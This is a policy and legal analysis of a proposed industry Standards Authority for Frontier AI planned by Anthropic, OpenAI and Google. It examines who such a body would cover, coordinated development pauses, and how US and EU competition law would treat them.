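A smaller group of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google was discussing a more demanding arrangement, a standards body, before Amodei's public call for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI said on 15 September that the work was under way, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Like the body Hassabis proposed in July, it would be modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers.

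The three companies first wanted the government involved. In July, Nguyen and colleagues thought that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator like FINRA. The White House drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Gold (2026) noted in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body.

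The fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. 李 reports that the order stalled because Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

By 24 September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The group's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. There seems to have been no public announcement since then of a launch, a member list or a threshold for joining.

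The plan reported in September gave the Authority several jobs:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release;
- setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- deciding who is qualified to audit models and companies.

Because the Seoul commitments are so loose, turning earlier promises into specific practices could matter a lot. If the Authority defined intolerable risk the same way for every company, a developer could no longer avoid stopping by choosing a lenient definition of its own. This would not be a general halt, but it would bring the companies closer to a shared condition for stopping.

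The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already does some of this work, but 李 reports that some members thought it lacked the resources for increasingly complicated tests. They wanted to add to CAISI's tests, but nobody had settled how to divide the work. Leaving the tests to CAISI would make the results more independent. The Authority might have more money and better access, but it would be testing the companies that fund it.

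Judging by the names under discussion, the planners also care about political access. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI from January 2025 to June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Others considered for leading roles included Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, were possible scientific advisers. The group hadn't yet contacted everyone on its list.

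A copy of FINRA without the government would also lack what makes FINRA work. Brokers who deal with the American public generally have to belong to FINRA by law, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Nobody has explained what the Authority could do to a developer that ignored its standards or never joined.

### Would the Authority shut rivals out?

According to the reports, Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessment. The Authority would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessing, but its membership rules were unsettled. Some people in the industry worried that the Authority would become a barrier to entry and that rivals, especially developers of open models, would have little say in the standards.

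The reply is that the boundary depends on capability, so a developer left out of the first round would still come under the standards once its models crossed the threshold. On this view, leaving a developer out only spares it expensive tests that its models don't yet need.

This addresses the complaint about who has to follow the rules, but not the one about who writes them. Suppose that in 2026 the three founders decide that a developer must be able to withdraw a model within a day of a serious incident. A developer that publishes its weights can't do that. If its next model crossed the threshold in 2027, the developer would be subject to a rule it could not obey and had no chance to oppose.

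Being left out can also cost a company sales. A hospital might buy only from developers whose models have passed the Authority's tests. A smaller developer with a suitable model would then lose the contract because its model was not capable enough to qualify for testing. The Authority could prevent this by letting any developer volunteer for assessment.

The choice of benchmark matters as much as the choice of rule. In September, a threshold of five points behind the leader would have excluded Meta on Epoch's index but narrowly included it on Artificial Analysis's. The founders' choice between two respectable indices could therefore determine whether one of their main rivals is covered, and it would be hard to persuade Meta that they had chosen neutrally.

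None of this shows that the three companies want to exclude anyone. They are among the strongest developers by almost any measure, and a small group can write a first draft faster than a large one. Meta's position is also awkward, because Zuckerberg reportedly tried to stop the idea. But the remedy is fairly cheap. The Authority could publish its threshold before applying it, and give developers below the threshold a vote on the standards or at least a formal chance to object. (Whether competition law would require something like this is a separate matter.)

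The boundary also suits some of the proposed duties better than others. Tests for dangerous abilities should apply to the strongest models, so a capability threshold makes sense for testing. It makes less sense for incident reports, because ordinary harms grow with the number of people using a product. Adding the user figures that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI reported to the outside estimate for Anthropic gives Meta about 28% of the total. The figures come from different dates and count some people several times, but a reporting scheme without Meta would clearly miss many incidents. The Authority could use a capability threshold for testing and a user threshold for incident reports.

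A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a more basic doubt, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about AI by founding another organisation, which may not solve the problem. This doubt has some basis, since all three planners founded the Forum in 2023, then signed at Seoul in 2024, the European code in 2025 and the Joint Commitment in 2026. The Authority would be their fifth arrangement in under four years. It would differ from the Forum mainly if it could test models or enforce its standards, which were the parts of the plan still undecided in September.

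### How well the definitions predict the lists

The Joint Commitment has six signatories, including all five companies named in the user rule. The overlap between the two lists, measured as the number of companies on both divided by the number on at least one, is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%.

The table uses the 12 developers that meet the compute rule, the eight that meet the wide benchmark rule and the five that meet the user rule. The closed-weight rule selects the same five companies as the user rule, so membership lists can't show which of those two rules fits better. For the Chinese commitments and the Open Secure AI Alliance, the table gives the highest possible overlap, given each group's size and the developers known not to have joined.

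| Agreement | Compute | Wide benchmark | Users or closed weights | What explains the list better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, six members in May 2024 | 29% | 40% | 57% | Willingness to meet its safety and funding conditions |
| Seoul commitments, 20 signatories | 39% | 22% | 25% | Invitations from the host governments |
| Chinese commitments, 17 signatories | at most 12% | at most 14% | 0% | Nationality |
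| EU code, 27 signatories including xAI | 15% | 13% | 14% | Doing business under European law |
| Open Secure AI Alliance, over 120 members | at most 7% | at most 4% | at most 2% | Commercial interest in open models |
| Joint Commitment, six signatories | 50% | 56% | 83% | Political access |
| Standards Authority, three planners | 25% | 38% | 60% | Being at or very near the top on benchmarks |

These percentages are only a rough guide. The compute data end in mid-2025 and the benchmark scores come from September 2026, so the comparison is unfair to agreements made before some of today's leading developers were well known. A long list also scores badly, even if it includes every important developer, because each extra member lowers the score. Seoul gets only 22% on the wide benchmark rule, although five of the eight companies that meet the rule signed.

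The user rule appears to explain the Joint Commitment well, but probably because it tracks something else. Seven of the 12 developers on the compute list are American, and all of those except Inflection signed. "American developers above 10^25 FLOP" therefore has an overlap of 86%, slightly better than the user rule, and it accounts for Nvidia. Much of that overlap depends on the nationality condition, without which it falls to 50%.

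The Standards Authority comes closest to a list based on capability. Its three planners, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are the only companies that met the strict benchmark rule in January or September. OpenAI met it both times, Google only in January, and Anthropic only in September.

A halt by the Authority's three founders would last about as long as one by the six signatories of the Joint Commitment, because Moonshot would end either halt at the same time. Adding Meta, xAI and Nvidia would bring in more users and more political support but would not make the halt longer.

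## How competition law treats each way of drawing the boundary

In September 2026, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. A club that adopted the sample agreement would invite the same kind of lawsuit, because its members would be competitors promising one another to produce less. If the club also set standards or issued certificates, rivals that couldn't get a certificate might sue too. The choice of boundary matters more for the risk of lawsuits from these rivals than for the risk of lawsuits from customers.

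### Promising to produce less

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price fixing and usually limits on output, are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons or whether the agreement caused any harm. A six-month halt is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could therefore treat it as illegal per se.

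The club's lawyers would argue for the rule of reason instead. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, courts sometimes prefer it when they have little experience with a type of agreement, or when a product can't exist unless competitors cooperate. The Supreme Court applied it to American college sports in 1984, since teams can't play each other without agreeing on rules. The colleges still lost because they had limited the number of football games on television. The Court held that a plain limit on output needs a justification even if nobody has proved that the sellers have market power.

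Courts may not accept safety as a justification for restricting competition. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't party to any sale. But a badly designed bridge also endangers people who didn't hire the engineer, so the argument has to rest mainly on the scale of the danger.

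Agreements to slow innovation have also led to antitrust cases. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced smog, and they settled without admitting guilt. AI developers would be holding back a possible danger rather than a remedy, but a court that applied the per se rule would not consider that difference.

The legal risk depends heavily on how companies arrange a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing in 2023. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops working on it, and other developers stop working on similar models until the problem is under control. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* assesses their four versions:

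- If each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement.
- If the developers sign a contract with one another, a court may well find a per se violation.
- If each developer signs separately with the same auditor, whose findings about one model oblige the others to stop, the risk is still serious, but the club has a better argument for the rule of reason.
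- If a law requires the pause, obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

The sample agreement is closest to the second version. It is harder to defend than Alaga and Schuett's contract because it stops all stronger models, including those that no test has found dangerous.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

The subscribers' case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim under section 1. The subscribers argue that they pay for a model and its later improvements, so if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly, they get less for the same monthly price (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want triple damages. If 50 million American subscribers each lost a dollar's worth of improvement a month, a six-month halt would cost them $300 million, and the companies could owe $900 million.

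The plaintiffs' evidence is mostly public, starting with the endorsements of Amodei's plan on 12 September, such as Elon Musk's reply that "Dario is right". Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs treat the waiver request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision not to wait as proof of intent.

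Musk's statement that "Dario is right" is an opinion and doesn't commit him to training anything more slowly. Altman's clearest promise was to give outside evaluators access, which doesn't limit anyone's output. The plaintiffs also concede that any slowdown hasn't yet affected the products they pay for. Their stronger evidence may be the working group in which, they allege, company representatives had met regularly since July. The first case conference is on 23 December 2026.

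A signed agreement to halt would remove most of these weaknesses, because the plaintiffs would no longer have to infer an agreement from posts and essays. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

### Europe's rule against limiting technical development

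Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". A promise not to build stronger models closely fits this list.

The European Commission enforced this part of the rule in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel. The three companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but they avoided competing to do so. The Commission treated this as collusion even though they hadn't fixed car prices.

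European law differs from the American per se rule in having a written exemption. Companies can claim it if they prove that their agreement

- improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- gives consumers a fair share of the benefit;
- contains no restriction that it could do without;
- doesn't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

In 1999 the European Commission granted an exemption to washing machine makers that had agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient machines. They held more than 90% of the European market, but they still competed on price, brand and performance. The Commission also counted the environmental benefit in their favour.

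A club of AI developers could say that its members would still compete on the price and speed of existing models, but they would stop competing to build the strongest one, which is the goal of much of the industry's spending. The last condition would also get harder to meet as the club grew to include everyone capable of building a stronger model.

An American waiver wouldn't solve this problem. Article 101 can apply to companies from anywhere if their agreement affects competition in Europe, and all the leading American developers want European customers.

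### Keeping rivals out

The second legal risk comes from refusing rivals something they need to compete. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a cooperative that bought office supplies for about 100 shops expelled one of them without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion was automatically ("per se") illegal only if the shop showed that the cooperative had market power or controlled something essential to competing. That is hard to show if the shop can buy its supplies elsewhere at a similar price.

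A certificate can be much harder to do without. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a gas industry association refused to give a heater its seal of approval, and gas companies allegedly wouldn't supply gas for heaters without one. The Supreme Court let the manufacturer's claim go ahead. A developer that lost hospital contracts because the Standards Authority wouldn't test its models would be in a similar position.

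*Allied Tube* (1988) is the case that should worry a standards body most. A fire safety association was about to allow plastic pipes, as well as steel ones, for electrical wiring in buildings. Steel companies, including Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The jury found that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly out of a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. It still found the company liable and awarded a plastic pipe maker $3.8 million in damages, before tripling. The Supreme Court upheld the result, but also said that private safety standards can help competition if they are based on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps interested companies from biasing them.

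The closed rule looks worst because developers of closed models who adopted the one-day withdrawal rule imagined earlier would be excluding a whole rival technology, much as the steel companies did. They might have good safety reasons, but Allied Tube also had a sincere safety concern.

Under a user threshold, a start-up might need a certificate to win customers and need customers to qualify for a certificate. Under a benchmark rule, a rival just below the line could challenge the founders' choice of index. A compute threshold is easier to defend because applicants can check a single number against their own records, but a developer like DeepSeek could fail to qualify because it uses compute efficiently.

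The procedural remedies suggested earlier for the Standards Authority would also help here, as would a right of appeal for developers that the club rejects. The Commission's guidelines on standards similarly favour open participation and fair access. These safeguards would not make the halt itself lawful, but they would let a club choose its members by capability and still offer certificates to non-members.

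### The same three companies in different markets

Under the rule of reason, a court usually asks whether the members have enough market power to do harm, and it usually starts with their share of the relevant market. Suppose a court applies this rule to a restriction agreed by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the planners of the Standards Authority. All the figures here are invented. Customers run 100 units of work a day on leading closed models, 90 of them on the three companies' models, and another 80 units on open-weight models. They pay $1 million a unit for the closed models and $20 million in total for the open ones, mostly to hosting companies.

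| Market | Three companies | Whole market | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed models only | 90 units | 100 units | 90% |
| Open-weight models included, measured by use | 90 units | 180 units | 50% |
| Open-weight models included, measured by revenue | $90 million | $120 million | 75% |

If the court accepts open-weight models as substitutes, the same three companies' share falls from 90% to 50% when measured by usage, but only to 75% when measured by revenue, which understates the use of open models. How the court measures share can therefore matter almost as much as how it defines the market.

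Counting open models would help the club's defence, but all three shares would still be too high for the defendants to win on market share alone. American courts are often reluctant to infer market power from a share below about 30%. For the three companies' share of use to fall to that level, customers would have to run 200 units on open models, twice as much as on all the leading closed models together.

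The court could use the hypothetical monopolist test to choose between these markets, but the evidence on substitution is mixed. Airbnb's use of Qwen supports the wider market, while some customers' need for the strongest model for difficult work supports the narrower one. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* also raises the question of whether models, chips and cloud services are separate markets or one market.

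Companies also define markets to suit the case they are making. When X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, they alleged that OpenAI had 80% of the generative AI chatbot market, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). The complaint put Grok's share at no more than a few percent (xAI, 2025). A narrow market helped xAI as a plaintiff. Grok's maker is now a defendant alongside OpenAI and would presumably prefer a wider market, but the subscribers' lawyers can quote its old complaint.

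### Does a better boundary make a weaker legal case?

A halt works best when no company outside the group can offer a stronger model. Customers who want a stronger model then can't get one elsewhere, which is close to what competition lawyers mean by market power. The most effective boundary is therefore, broadly, also the most suspect under the rule of reason and the last condition of the European exemption. The ten developers most likely to sustain a six-month halt would find it harder to show that competition survived than Anthropic and OpenAI would if they halted alone.

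The argument has less force if a court applies the per se rule, because market share would no longer matter. A bare halt by only Anthropic and OpenAI could be just as illegal as one by all ten. In a case about an alliance between two airlines, a federal appeals court also explained that the label "joint venture" doesn't rule out the stricter standards, according to Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025*.

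Market share and effectiveness do not always rise together as a club grows. Adding Meta to a club of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would raise its share of consumers without lengthening the halt, whereas adding Moonshot would lengthen the halt while probably adding little to the club's share of American sales. Broader membership can even reduce the legal risk from exclusion, because a club that admits every capable developer leaves fewer rivals with a reason to sue.

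The agreement's terms conflict with competition law more directly than its boundary does. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to work, but also prove that the competitors had an agreement. For example, the inspection reports that let members catch cheating quickly would also be excellent evidence for a plaintiff.

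### Proposals for exemptions and guidance

Researchers noticed the conflict well before anyone proposed a specific halt. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cited the engineers' case as a warning, but argued that competing developers could still work together if they followed the right antitrust procedures. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined the problem at length in 2021, mainly under European law. They wanted companies to design cooperation on AI safety with competition law in mind from the start.

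The legal uncertainty has since grown in one respect. The two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, according to Just Security. They later opened a public inquiry into the subject. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, noted in its submission that some technology companies and former antitrust enforcers want guidance that covers AI.

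On 23 July 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to exempt some cooperation on AI security from antitrust law (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) sponsored the Senate version. A company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security, according to PolicyRisk (2026), and the bill wouldn't permit price fixing, dividing up markets or similar core violations. A general limit on output would probably count as a core violation, so the bill looks too narrow to protect the sample agreement.

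The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) could still help a halt indirectly. Its definition of "unauthorized access" includes systematic querying designed to distil a model's capabilities. If developers could safely share what they know about such copying, they might block more of it, which would slow the outsiders that depend on it.

A House proposal, Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, came closer to covering a halt. It would exempt companies that exchange information or assistance solely to coordinate strategies for reducing AI security risks "via delaying", though it might protect discussions about a delay more clearly than a promise to delay.

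Both texts refer to "2 or more" non-federal entities and don't mention training compute, benchmarks or users there. They limit the exemption by the purpose of the cooperation, not by who takes part. This is sensible for an exemption because a small security company may know something useful about an attack, and Congress wouldn't have to update a list of frontier developers every year.

A broad antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but in September the plaintiffs in *Buist* wrote that Congress had enacted none. Giving a personal opinion, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious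 of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the combination would protect the leading companies from challengers. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates that the administration takes much the same view. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

The suspicion is reasonable, since a six-month halt would save the leaders a lot of money while they kept selling their existing models. But the suspicion is weaker for the sample agreement than for an exclusive standards body, because the leaders would also lose part of their lead during the halt.

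Antitrust experts mostly prefer guidance to a new law. A panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether agreements to slow the release of AI need special protection. Most rejected an exemption, and one panellist noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Many wanted the agencies to give advice, for example through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate implies.

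That advice suits joint testing or incident reports better than a halt. A favourable letter would reassure members about legal action by the Justice Department, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue.

### What the law gives FINRA

The founders of the Standards Authority want to copy FINRA, but FINRA's power over brokers rests on legislation. A 1938 law allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and since 1983 most brokers who deal with the public have had to join one. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rule changes and hears appeals from brokers whom FINRA has punished or refused to admit. FINRA generally has to admit any registered broker who meets its standards.

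Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange show why government supervision matters. The Exchange told its members to cut their private wires to a Texas broker, Harold Silver, without giving him a reason or a hearing. The Court ruled for Silver in 1963 because nothing in securities law justified treating him this way, and the SEC had no power to review the decision. In 1975 the Court let the Exchange fix its members' commissions, which would normally be a per se antitrust violation, because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates and the SEC had actively used it.

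A private Standards Authority would be closer to the Exchange in Silver v. New York Stock Exchange. No regulator would approve its benchmarks or hear an appeal from Meta, and if its members agreed to a halt, they couldn't argue that Congress had put a public agency in charge of the decision.

A law modelled on the one behind FINRA could require every developer above a threshold to join and let an agency approve both the threshold and any halt. Competitors would then no longer decide among themselves who had to stop, which would remove most of the legal risk in the United States. The law could also require Moonshot to join before selling its models in the United States, but it couldn't prevent Moonshot from building a stronger model in China.
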